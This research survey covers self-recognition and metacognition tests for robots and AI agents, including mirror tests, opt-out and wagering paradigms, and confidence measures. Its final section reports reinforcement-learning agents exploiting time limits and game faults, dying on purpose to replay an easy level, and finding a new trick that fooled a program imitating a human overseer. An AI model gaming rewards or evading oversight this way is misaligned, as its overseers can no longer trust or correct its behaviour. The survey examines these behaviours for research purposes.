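Nico learned a few probabilities, while the programmers supplied the three explanations, including the one labelled "self", and the software that picks out moving shapes. The program ignores the direction of movement, so it would probably classify a fan as part of Nico if the fan ran whenever Nico's motors did. The learned probabilities are a very small self-model because they predict the arm's motion, but Nico didn't use its classification of the reflection for anything. Gold and Scassellati concede that this was not a complete mark test, because Nico never learned its own appearance or connected a spot in the mirror with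 a spot on its body. They don't expect those steps to be very difficult, and they suggest that the mirror test may only measure how well an organism adapts to new kinds of visual feedback.

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, used a standard statistical test and no neural network to identify which objects belong to an agent's body. Their program sends random control signals to a simulated room full of objects. Suppose a drone rises 9 cm more, on average, after signal 3 than after no signal. The program then shuffles the record of when it sent the signal many times. If the shuffled records hardly ever give a difference that large, the drone counts as part of the body. In rooms with a mirror, the program had to flag both its real parts and their reflections. With the strictest threshold, its F1 scores ranged from 0.81 for the joints of a robot arm to 0.99 for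 a set of lamps.

Sun and colleagues say that this helps a system pass the mirror test "to some degree". But the program puts bodies and reflections in one category, since both respond to its signals. An animal that passes the mark test has to treat them differently, looking at the reflection but touching its own skin.

### A robot facing its double

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) gave their robot, TIAGo, a harder comparison: a similar robot making the same gestures. Their method comes from *active inference*, a theory that the brain perceives and acts by reducing its prediction errors. TIAGo keeps an estimate of its joint angles and corrects it whenever its joint sensors measure different angles or its hand appears somewhere unexpected in the camera image.

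Before the test, a network had learned which directions of movement in the picture go with moving the arm left or right. TIAGo then waved in front of the mirror, with pauses of random length. After about ten seconds of data, a second network could predict the position of the reflected hand from the joint angles. TIAGo kept waving and added up its evidence. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the error, each picture contributed

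ln p − e²/2σ²

where p is the first network's probability that TIAGo caused the movement, e is the distance between the predicted and seen positions of the hand, and σ is the usual size of that distance. An error of 3σ costs 4 more than an error of 1σ, which makes the "self" explanation about 55 times less likely.

TIAGo recognised its reflection from ten positions, ten times each. It rejected the other robot in the same number of trials, and it also rejected a person who tried to copy its movements. Lanillos and colleagues expect it to accept a perfectly synchronised double, but point out that a person would also feel in control of an arm that always moved as commanded.

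The two networks learned their tasks from data, but the engineers programmed the waving, the rule that the largest moving patch is the hand, and the amount of evidence needed to answer "it's me". It isn't clear how much each network contributed to the result. TIAGo collected training data in front of the mirror only when the first network classified the movement as TIAGo's own, so the second network had no training data from encounters with the other robot. Repeating the test with one network disabled at a time would show which one lets TIAGo distinguish itself from the other robot.

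As a side effect, TIAGo's estimate of its own arm's position sometimes shifted towards the other robot's or the person's hand, and the real arm followed. An observer could easily have mistaken this for deliberate imitation.

A test with several identical robots goes further, because a robot can't tell its reflection from the others by appearance. *Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes such a test among the applications of its software for brain-like networks. Three identical robots move in front of one mirror, and each has to find its own reflection. In training, each robot learns what movement to expect from its own commands, and in the test it looks for the reflection that best matches that expectation. The programmers gave the robots the task of choosing the best match. A pass shows that a robot can pick out its own movement from similar movements, but not that it knows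 what it looks like.

### The mark test in four steps

None of these robots had to find a mark. Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, broke the mark test down into what a subject has to do:

1. Work out that the figure in the mirror is itself, from its looks, its movement or both.
2. Notice that something on the face doesn't belong there.
3. Convert the mark's place in the reflection into a place on its own body.
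4. Reach for that place, either in one planned movement or by watching its hand in the mirror, perhaps with touch to correct the last part.

They then built a system for Nao, a small humanoid, which learned only some of this. The system took step 1 for granted. For step 2, a network learned to predict the picture of the robot's face in the mirror from the angles of its head. A mark shows up as a prediction error, but eyes and reflections of light cause errors too. The program therefore calculates, for every pixel,

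(error − usual error) / variance of the error

Suppose a pixel on the cheek and a pixel on the eye each have an error of 40 grey levels. The cheek's usual error is 2, with a variance of 4, so its pixel scores 9.5. The eye's usual error is 20, with a variance of 400, so its pixel scores 0.05. When Hoffmann and colleagues left out the variance, many parts of the face stood out and the program no longer picked out the mark properly.

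They simplified steps 3 and 4 the most. They moved the robot's arm by hand to marks at different places on its face, and a small network learned which joint angles matched which positions in the picture. The robot could then touch sticky notes of several colours and sizes. The same design worked on a second Nao with different covers and touch-sensitive skin on its face, but only after they repeated the training. So the method isn't tied to one face, though this result doesn't show that a robot can transfer what it has learned to a new one.

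This system touches the mark without checking whose face is in the mirror, which is the part of the mark test that interests most people. If the robot saw a marked Nao through a window, it would presumably touch its own face. It also doesn't calculate where the mark is in space. The mirror stood at a fixed distance, and at twice that distance the reflection would look half as large. A mark 4 cm from the middle of the face would then appear where a mark at 2 cm used to, and unless the program corrects for size, the hand would miss by about 2 cm.

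| System | Learned | Supplied by the engineers | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and Scassellati | How often the arm moves when the motors run | Three explanations to choose from | The robot can match the timing of movement |
| Sun and colleagues | Which objects respond to which signals | The random signals and the statistical test | The program can find whatever it controls |
| Lanillos and colleagues | Where the reflected hand should appear | The waving and the threshold for "it's me" | The robot can match timing and position |
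| Zeng and colleagues | What movement its commands produce | The search for the best match | The robot can tell its movement from similar ones |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The face, and arm poses for marks | The assumption that the reflection is the robot | The robot can find an unusual spot and touch it |

Engineers could probably combine these programs into a robot that passes the whole test, and each part would still be a self-model if the robot used it to act. But such a pass would mostly show that the engineers know what the test requires. General-purpose models are a more interesting case, since nobody built them to recognise a reflection.

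### Vision-language agents at simulated mirrors

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) places a mark on a simulated body that faces a mirror. A vision-language model has to move the body's hand to the mark in small steps. The scene is the same at all four levels of difficulty, but the instructions get shorter. At level 0, they mention the mirror and include a worked line of reasoning to follow. Level 1 omits the reasoning, level 2 also omits any mention of the mirror, and level 3 also omits the fact that the mark is on the model's own body.

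People succeeded every time. Of the 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at level 0, with 50 per cent, and GPT-4.1 did best at level 1, with 27 per cent. No model succeeded at level 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at level 3, in 3 per cent of trials. Some models did worse than random movement because they kept steering the hand towards the reflected body instead of the real one. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful, because a tester who had run only level 0 would have greatly overestimated what the best model could do unaided.

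Ziliotto and colleagues used a wider set of controls in a simulated room where an agent has to find the cube that matches its own body colour. Each model played 21 episodes in each condition, choosing among three cubes, so the chance level was 33 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 90 per cent of the time when the mirror showed only its own body.

Chance could explain Claude's 52 per cent success rate without a mirror. Guessing does at least as well about 6 per cent of the time, and the study included eight models, so one such result isn't surprising.

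In the misleading-cue condition, the instructions began by telling the agent the wrong colour for its robot body. Claude's score fell from 90 per cent in the plain condition to 14 per cent, although the mirror came into view in every episode. GPT-5.1 scored 52 per cent with or without the false statement. A high score in the plain condition therefore doesn't show that an agent will trust the mirror over other information.

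In the occluded reflection condition, Claude scored 48 per cent and no other model scored more than 24. This result is hard to interpret because the task also changed. The agents had to name a colour instead of choosing a cube, and their instructions were to explore the room and observe the other robots, with no mention of the agents' own colour.

*Several similar bodies.* This is the self-finding test described earlier, in which the best models still succeeded about 70 per cent of the time.

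The agents' statements about themselves were a poor guide to what they had seen and which cube they would choose. Without a mirror, Claude named a colour for its body in every episode and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95 per cent. With a mirror in the room, Claude named a colour before the mirror came into view in 62 per cent of episodes. After the misleading cue, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right colour at some point in 95 per cent of episodes but chose the right cube in only 33 per cent. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-referring language alone is no evidence that an agent has identified itself by sight. Little evidence is therefore lost when an agent has no language in which to report.

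A mirror can also disrupt a robot's performance for reasons unrelated to self-recognition. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on ordinary tasks, such as stacking blocks, with mirrors nearby. With one mirror, the success rates of four recent robot controllers fell from 61–73 per cent to 16–33 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, working through robot tools, dropped only from 65 to 62.5 per cent, but it fell to 47.5 per cent on a mirrored tabletop. Some robots seemed to reach for reflected objects. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, the researchers repeated the trials for two of the controllers with matt panels of the same shape. In 120 matched trials with two panels, one controller failed 42 only when the panels were reflective and 3 only when they were matt. A robot may therefore fail a mark test because it cannot cope with reflections of any kind.

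### Using these controls without language

Three of the four conditions need no language. A tester can remove the mirror, preferably replacing it with a matt panel so that the obstacle remains. The tester can also add similar bodies, as long as an agent that picks the wrong one fails the task. Finally, the tester can occlude the reflection if the task stays the same.

An agent that doesn't understand language can't be given a false sentence, but the tester can mislead it with a marker. If the agent has learned during training that a ring marks its own body, the tester can put the ring round another body's reflection and see whether the agent follows the ring or the movement. Where the levels of *MirrorBench* shorten the instructions, the tester can train copies of the agent with less and less help: one that has practised with marks and mirrors, one that has used mirrors only to find objects,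 and one that has never seen a mirror. It is useful to record the order of events for any agent, since a choice made before the mirror came into view can't depend on the reflection.

### A checklist for a robot mirror test

1. For each of the four steps of the mark test, write down whether the robot learned it, and from what data, or whether someone programmed it.
2. Test the robot on ordinary tasks beside the mirror, to check that reflections don't disrupt it.
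3. Compare the mirror with a matt panel and with a window that has an identical robot behind it. The second robot should make the same kinds of movement at its own times, and in some trials copy the first with a short delay.
4. In some of the window trials, mark only the robot behind the glass. In others, mark only the robot being tested, where it can't see the mark.
5. Move and tilt the mirror after training, and put marks in places that the robot has never practised reaching.
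6. Film the reach. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest recording where the subject looks, how long the movement takes, whether touch corrects it, and whether the hand goes to the wrong side of the face. A distorting mirror can show whether the subject is steering by the reflection.
7. Feed the program joint readings from another occasion. A robot that recognises itself by its movement should stop doing so.
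8. Run enough trials to rule out luck. With three identical reflections, a robot that guesses will be right five times in a row once in 243 attempts.

Several results suggest that a robot passed the mirror test because of its programming. If the robot identifies itself before it has moved, it may be using a stored picture or an answer someone wrote into the program. If it touches its own face when the robot behind the window is marked, its program probably treats every such face as its own. If its reaches are accurate until the mirror moves, that suggests it is using a stored list of arm poses. If its verdict stays the same when it is given the wrong joint readings, the verdict can't depend on a match between its movements and those in the mirror.

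A robot saying "it's me" in front of a mirror is not evidence of a self-model unless the robot also uses the reflection. A tester can check this by giving the robot a task it hasn't been prepared for, such as getting its arm through a gap it can see only in the mirror.

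## Testing whether an agent knows what it knows

In the simulated room without a mirror, some agents named a colour for a body they had never seen. To find out whether a system can tell when it lacks an answer, an experimenter has to offer it a better option than guessing. Animal researchers let their subjects decline the question, bet on their answer or look for more information. All three methods test metacognition without language.

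### Declining, betting and looking again

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995, with a dolphin as the subject. As Hampton recounts in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the dolphin heard a tone and pressed the left paddle if it was 2,100 Hz or the right paddle if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, so the highest of them were almost impossible to tell from the target. A third paddle cancelled the trial and brought an easy 1,200 Hz tone instead. The dolphin seldom pressed it after low tones but pressed it more and more as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. It also slowed down and wavered between the paddles on hard trials, according to Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*

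An *opt-out test* lets the subject decline to answer. Most later versions add forced trials, on which the subject has to answer. A subject that declines when it is likely to be wrong should be more accurate on the trials it chooses to answer than on the forced ones.

Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, let rats decline a test before it began. The rats had learned to classify noises of 2 to 3.6 seconds as short and those of 4.4 to 8 seconds as long. Scientific American's *Rat-Think* reports that a correct answer earned a large food reward, a wrong answer earned nothing and declining earned a small reward. The rats declined more often when a noise's length was hard to judge, as with a noise of 4.4 seconds.

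Hampton tested memory in rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test of finding that picture among others. It had to choose before seeing the test pictures. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining the test always earned a food it liked less. Monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they were forced to take. When Hampton left out the first picture, so there was nothing to remember, they declined almost every time.

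In a *wagering test*, the subject answers, then bets on its answer before learning whether it was right. In the version Ferrigno et al. (2019) describe, a large bet wins or loses three tokens and a small bet always wins one. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, a large bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average. This is more than the small bet's one token only if *p* is above two thirds, so good betting requires some estimate of *p*. Monkeys place more large bets after correct answers than after errors.

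*Information-seeking tests* need the least training. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes that subjects could bend down and look through. Chimpanzees, orangutans and children looked more often when they hadn't seen which tube the food went into. Rhesus monkeys later did the same, but capuchin monkeys gave mixed results, and the one arctic fox that Eaton and colleagues tested looked no more often when it needed to. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* reports that rats looked behind them much more often when the task required a cue from there.

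### A rule that gives the same figures

Suppose an agent takes an opt-out test with two possible answers. It gets 90 per cent right on the easy half of the trials and 55 per cent right on the hard half. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.6 for declining. If the agent answers the easy trials and declines the hard ones when it can, its accuracy is 72.5 per cent on forced trials, where it cannot decline, and 90 per cent on the trials it chooses to answer.

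An agent can produce this difference without self-knowledge. One that has only learned the rule "decline stimuli that look like these" gets exactly the same figures, and that rule doesn't depend on what the agent knows on a particular trial.

To separate the two, a tester has to compare trials of equal difficulty. Suppose the agent sees the answer clearly on 80 per cent of easy trials and guesses on the rest, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. On hard trials it sees the answer clearly 10 per cent of the time, so it is right 55 per cent of the time. An agent that can tell when it is guessing will decline some easy trials and answer some hard ones.

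| How the agent decides | Trials declined | Accuracy on chosen trials | Accuracy on chosen easy trials | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0% | 72.5% | 90% | 0.725 |
| Declines hard-looking stimuli | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Declines whenever it would have to guess | 55% | 100% | 100% | 0.78 |

On forced easy trials, all three agents score 90 per cent. Only the one that monitors itself does better when it can choose. A reinforcement-learning agent might never learn to monitor itself, because the extra reward is small. Learning the rule raises its average reward by 0.025, and monitoring itself adds only another 0.03 and may require a much more complicated policy.

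The rule can still involve some self-knowledge. An agent that keeps an error rate for each type of rock, like the one described earlier, has a model of its own abilities. But an agent could also decline certain rocks out of habit, without keeping any error rate. To tell these apart, the tester can lower the reward for declining from 0.6 to 0.5. If the agent can see the new reward and knows it gets 55 per cent of the hard trials right, it should start answering them at once, whereas an agent with a fixed habit will go on declining.

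Hampton calls a mechanism *public* if it relies on information that an onlooker could use just as well, and *private* if it relies on access to one's own mental states. Several public mechanisms could explain the dolphin's behaviour. It may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom led to a reward. It may have used its own hesitation as a signal to press the third paddle. Or, in what Hampton calls *response competition*, the urge to press left or right may have been weak on hard trials, so that the dolphin pressed the third paddle by default.

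New stimuli can rule out the possibility that an animal has only learned which range of stimuli to decline. Hampton suggests testing the dolphin with 3,100 Hz against tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. If it had learned something general, it should still decline the hardest tones. Offering the choice to decline before the test removes response competition and most of the opportunity to hesitate. The rat experiment did this but didn't include new sounds, so the rats may have learned to decline particular durations.

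Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take each test before it began, and they had new pictures every day. Their choices might still have depended on the length of the delay, since they declined more tests after long delays. But Eaton and colleagues note that the monkeys stayed accurate even after long delays if they could choose which tests to take. A rule of declining after long delays wouldn't produce this, because it doesn't distinguish the pictures a monkey remembers from those it has forgotten. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation. The monkeys might instead have noticed whether they were generally alert, perhaps from their posture.

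### The associative objection

Le Pelley (2012) argues in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning can explain why monkeys avoid the hardest trials of a perceptual test. An associative learner might store the average reward for each response to each stimulus. In the example above, answering a hard stimulus yields an average of 0.55 and declining yields 0.6, so the learner declines. If it treats similar stimuli alike, it will also decline new stimuli that resemble the ones it has learned to decline, all without representing its own uncertainty.

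Justin Couchman and colleagues had tried to prevent such learning in 2010 by delaying the feedback. Their monkeys received the rewards and penalties for several trials together, and still avoided the hardest trials. But delay only slows the learning. Suppose a learner credits every response with the total reward from a block of four trials. The other three trials add the same amount on average regardless of the response, so over enough blocks declining still averages 0.05 more than answering. Delayed feedback is an even weaker control for a reinforcement-learning agent, because its training algorithm is designed to handle delayed rewards.

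Memory tests are harder to explain this way. A monkey may remember a picture on one trial and forget it on another, so it can't use its past payoffs with that picture to judge whether it remembers it now. Wagering experiments add some support. Hampton describes monkeys whose betting carried over from perceptual tests to a memory test, but they also answered more slowly when they were wrong, so their own slowness could have guided the bets in both. *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task* reports that neither visual cues nor reaction times explained the bets of two monkeys that reported decisions with their eyes.

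Response competition could explain the looking in the tube experiments, because the animals can look and choose at the same time. If it did, a better reward should make an animal grab a tube sooner and look less. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that apes looked more when the reward was better, even when they had seen where the food was. When looking took more effort, the apes made fewer unnecessary looks but still looked when they needed to.

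Specialists once disagreed sharply about whether simpler mechanisms could explain the results. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, wrote that low-level mechanisms were enough to explain the data from existing methods, two years after their own rat study. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, argued that associative mechanisms explained some of the important results poorly. Subias and colleagues now report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. They add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so finding such a cue doesn't by itself rule out metacognition.

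Another objection is that an animal may be uncertain without knowing that it is. It may feel anxious on a hard trial and decline the test to escape the feeling. The definition of a self-model used here doesn't require the animal to know that it is uncertain. An internal signal represents the animal's own state if it tracks how weak a memory is and the animal uses it to decide whether to take a test. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can separate the ability to remember from the ability to judge one's memory. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys with such damage whose judgements about their memories no longer matched what they remembered.

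### When monitoring pays

An agent may fail an opt-out test because it never had a reason to learn to monitor itself. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) simulates animals that each choose 100 times between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a task that pays *R* if they succeed. Their chance of success, P, is drawn each time from a beta distribution with mean μ and a second parameter, φ. P varies more when φ is lower.

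Each animal inherits a level of metacognition *M*, between 0 and 1, and a bias *B*, between −1 and 1. It estimates its chance of success as

estimate = P + noise + B

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 − *M*. It attempts the task if the estimate multiplied by *R* is above 1. At the end of its life, it pays a cost of *cM* for its metacognition, and animals with higher net payoffs leave more offspring.

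Metacognition evolved when success was hard to predict, and more strongly when the task was usually difficult but offered a large reward, because only an animal that could recognise its good opportunities could benefit from them. Otherwise the animals mostly evolved a fixed bias towards attempting or declining the task.

The model's equations show why. The table shows how much more an agent gains over 100 choices by knowing P exactly than by always attempting the task or always declining it. Those two strategies give the same average reward in both rows.

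| Task | Chance of success varies a lot (φ = 2) | Chance of success varies little (φ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time, pays 2 | 25 | 9 |
| Succeeds a quarter of the time, pays 4 | 41 | 15 |

Watson set the cost of full metacognition at values from 5 to 20. Knowing P exactly is therefore worth any of these costs when the chance of success varies a lot, but only the lower ones when it varies less. A tester should make a similar calculation for an artificial agent's training. If every training trial was about equally hard, the agent's failure to decline the right ones is weak evidence of what it could have learned.

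The model is based on the assumption that the opt-out test measures metacognition. Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if the animals estimated the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success. The same ambiguity affects agents that estimate how much reward to expect.

### Reading confidence from a network

A tester can look for a number that acts as a program's confidence and check whether it predicts the program's errors. *Type-2 sensitivity* measures how well it does so. For each confidence threshold, the tester calculates the share of correct answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. Plotting the first share against the second gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as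 half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

This measure can also mistake knowledge of stimuli for self-monitoring. Suppose an agent in the earlier example has high confidence on every easy trial and low confidence on every hard one. Easy trials make up 62 per cent of its correct answers and 18 per cent of its wrong ones, so the area is

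0.62 × 0.82 + ½(0.62 × 0.18 + 0.38 × 0.82) = 0.72

If an agent's confidence depends only on a trial's difficulty, it doesn't vary within the easy trials or within the hard ones, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for each set. An agent that knows when it is guessing would score 0.81 overall, 0.94 on the easy trials and 0.59 on the hard ones. It can't reach 1 because it can't tell which of its guesses are correct. Testers should therefore report the area separately for each level of difficulty.

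In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) looked for confidence in agents that had not been trained to report it. The agents watched a patch of dots, some of which moved left or right together while the rest moved at random. They then moved a simulated arm to the target on the matching side. Like many reinforcement-learning agents, they had an *actor* output, which chooses actions, and a *critic* output, which estimates future reward. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the critic's estimate just before the arm touched a target was roughly the expected chance of being right.

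In ten agents, the critic's estimate rose as more of the dots moved together, much as the confidence ratings of 13 people did in a similar task. Wispinski and colleagues compared the shapes of the two curves, but they did not report a correlation between the agents' estimates and the human ratings, or type-2 sensitivity, which measures how well confidence separates correct choices from wrong ones. A critic that responded only to how noisy the dots were would produce the same kind of curve. Comparing its estimates for correct and wrong choices at the same noise level could show whether it tracked more than the noise.

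Even a critic that predicted individual errors wouldn't be enough for a self-model. During training, the critic's estimates help improve the actor. After training, the actor selects actions without them, so a tester could delete them and the arm would move exactly as before. The agent would need a way to act on the estimates, such as an option to decline.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) describes agents that had to classify a faint cue in a grid world and output their confidence. A separate module, which Phua calls the self-model, received a summary of the agent's memory and its intended action. When Phua replaced this module's output with zeros, average accuracy across 20 trained agents fell from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, while type-2 sensitivity, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Phua compares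 the result to blindsight, in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

The wiring guaranteed this result. The confidence output read only from the module that Phua disabled, while the part that chose actions read from elsewhere. Once its input was all zeros, the confidence output stayed at about 0.54 on every trial, and a constant always has an area of 0.5. The agents also didn't discover self-monitoring through reward. They learned their actions by imitating a program that knew the right answers, and a supervised signal trained their confidence to predict whether they were correct. A network can learn to predict its own errors when trained to, as the 0.92 shows, but the ablation doesn't establish that self-monitoring has to depend on a separate module.

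The scoring in this task also gave the agents no reason to decline. High confidence counted as a bet that gained 1 point if the answer was correct and lost 1 if it was wrong, while low confidence counted as opting out and scored 0. With two possible answers, a guess also scores 0 on average. Unless declining scores higher than guessing, an agent that knows when it is guessing has no reason to decline.

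*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier agent that used predictions of its own errors to choose what to do in a simulated room with a few objects. One network, the world model, learned how the agent's actions related to what it saw. A second network, called the self-model, learned to predict how large the world model's errors would be over the next few steps for any proposed action. The agent favoured actions with large predicted errors. It first learned about its own movement, then turned to the objects once its movement became predictable.

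This is a form of information-seeking, and the second network is a self-model by the definition used here because the agent acts on a prediction of its own errors. But that network received only recent pictures and a proposed action. It could learn which situations usually led to errors, much like an agent that recognises hard-looking stimuli, but it had no access to what the world model had learned so far. A large error also doesn't always mean there is something to learn. For example, when the agent pushes an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the push, so the world model can't learn to infer the force from the pictures.

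### A protocol for an agent that can decline

Suppose the rock-sorting agent now plays a memory game. It sees a rock, the screen goes blank for several moves, and it then has to pick the same rock out of four. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong choice earns nothing.

1. *Set the payment.* A guess is worth 0.25, so declining should pay more than that but less than the agent earns when it remembers the rock. Train the agent with several payments, shown as a bar on the screen. Declining should take as many moves as answering, because otherwise an agent that values early rewards may decline just to save time.
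2. *Check that it uses both options.* An agent that always answers or always declines gives the tester nothing to compare. If it does either, change the payment and train it further.
3. *Separate the choice from the test.* Switch off learning. Offer the choice after the delay but before the four rocks appear. On a random third of trials, remove the option to decline.
4. *Compare like with like.* Calculate chosen and forced accuracy separately for each type of rock and each length of delay. With 200 forced trials at 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a 10-point advantage on chosen trials would be easy to detect.
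5. *Change the material.* Use rocks the agent has never seen, and include trials that begin with a blank screen instead of a rock. An agent that monitors its memory should decline almost all of the blank ones.
6. *Disturb its memory.* On a random half of trials, add noise to the network's stored activations during the delay and leave the screen unchanged. The agent should decline more often when the noise has made it likely to fail. Use several strengths of noise, including some too weak to affect accuracy, since an agent might decline whenever its memory looks unusual.
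7. *Add an onlooker.* Train another program to predict the agent's errors on forced trials from the rock, the delay and the agent's visible behaviour before the choice. Then use it to predict accuracy on the trials where the agent had a choice. If the agent beats those predictions on the tests it accepts, it is using information that the onlooker lacks.
8. *Change the payment again.* Use an amount that the agent never saw in training. It should accept more tests when declining pays less and fewer when it pays more.

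If an agent adjusts to the new reward but does no better on chosen trials than on forced ones of the same type, it probably knows how often it gets each type of rock right, but not whether it remembers the one it has just seen. If it does better on chosen trials with familiar rocks but not with new ones, its self-monitoring works only for familiar material. An agent that never declines a blank trial may not have learned that an empty screen leaves it with nothing to remember. The tester can check this by letting it give up a little reward to see the rock again before the test. If it does so as often after a clear view as after a blank screen, it isn't using its memory to decide when to look.

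## When agents exploit time limits, resets and simulator faults

An agent may know how well it remembers a rock without knowing that its game will stop after a fixed number of moves. Some agents nevertheless act as if they knew. A simulated hopping robot throws itself forward just before time runs out, and a game-playing agent gets itself killed so that it replays an easy level. This behaviour could come from knowing that the run is bounded and artificial, or from a habit that training happened to reward.

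### Why the best action depends on the time left

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor. A coin worth 1 is one step to its left, a coin worth 10 is five steps to its right, and picking up either coin ends the episode. With three steps remaining, the agent can't reach the large coin, so it should go left and take the small coin. With five or more steps remaining, it should go right, even though the corridor looks the same in both cases.

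Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the remaining time is therefore part of the environment's state. An agent that can neither see it nor work it out can't tell some states apart (*state-aliasing*), so it has to treat them the same way. Suppose the agent is equally likely to reach this spot with three or ten steps remaining. On average, always going right earns 5, always going left earns 1, and choosing by the remaining time earns 5.5. An agent that ignores the limit can still earn 91 per cent of the possible reward, so a tester should look at what it does with three steps remaining, not at its score.

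The score is more informative in another of their tasks, where the agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, but the agent loses 1 for every later step in the trap, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. In a 20-step episode, an agent with no sense of time can do no better than score 0 by never jumping, so an agent with a positive average score must be keeping time somehow.

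### How training treats the cut-off

Many algorithms learn a *value* for each state, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. After each step, they move the value of the old state towards a target:

target = r + γv(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the cell next to the large coin is worth 10, the next cell 9 and the one after that 8.1. If the agent goes right with three steps left, its last move takes it from three steps away to two steps away. The right target for that move depends on why the episode stops:

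- If the limit is part of the task, no more reward can follow. The target is r alone, which is 0. The value then has to depend on the time left as well as the place, because the same cell is worth 8.1 when there is time to reach the coin.
- If the limit only serves to give the agent varied experience in training, the real task would go on. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

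When the limit is real but the agent has no clock, the same cell gets a target of 0 on some visits and a positive one on others. The cell's value settles in between, and the error spreads to earlier cells. Pardo and colleagues showed this on a small grid with three-step episodes. The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. With a clock, the agent stayed put in those cases, since every move carried a penalty of 1.

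A tester needs to know how training treated the time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot on 200-step episodes using partial-episode bootstrapping, which includes an estimate of the rewards the agent would have earned had the episode continued. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. If such an agent ignores a time limit in a test, it is doing what training taught it, so the result isn't evidence that it couldn't have learned the limit.

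When runs had a real limit of 300 steps and the robot received the time left as an input, it instead learned to leap forward at the end to gain distance, which would have made it fall if the run had continued. A rule such as "leap when this input is nearly at its final value" would be enough to produce what looks like planning.

### Counting steps

An agent without a clock can track a time limit by counting its own steps, provided the limit never changes. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), networks with memory kept a count in their hidden units, while networks without memory kept time through their own actions, as a person might time a minute by walking round a table. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes agents that learned to mark intervals of two to five steps, and *Chronocooked* (2026) is a benchmark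 for this kind of timing.

An agent can count its steps without any idea that its run will end. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes digital organisms that gained fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost fitness by stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Evolution had fitted the count to that trail, so on a longer trail the organism would presumably have stopped too early.

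### What documented exploits involve

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks on Atari games. The strategy creates variants of a network by adding random noise to its weights, plays an episode with each variant and shifts the weights towards the highest-scoring ones. In the game Q\*bert, one network completed the first level and then hopped about in no obvious pattern. For reasons the researchers don't know, the game didn't move on to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score rose to nearly a million.

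In another solution, the player jumped off the platform whenever an enemy was right beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to win back the lost life, and the cycle began again. (Lehman and colleagues report instead that the game didn't count the jump as a lost life.)

The network did not trigger the million-point exploit reliably. With the same weights, it got a low score in 22 of 30 runs that differed only in their starting conditions. A player that knew what triggered the fault could have steered towards it, at least from some of those starts. This network seems to have learned a way of playing that sometimes triggered it.

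In the game *Road Runner*, agents trained to maximise the score learn to die at a precise moment on the first level. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that the agent then repeats part of that level, where it earns more than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. They tried to prevent all deaths on the first level with a program that imitated a human overseer's decisions to block fatal moves. This worked well early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent had found a new version of the trick. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote. The program apparently didn't recognise the danger there.

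This is close to an experiment that moves a fault, but it isn't a clean one, because the overseer had blocked deaths from the start and the agent may have had no earlier trick to transfer. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's behavior as a random search for situations that fooled the program.

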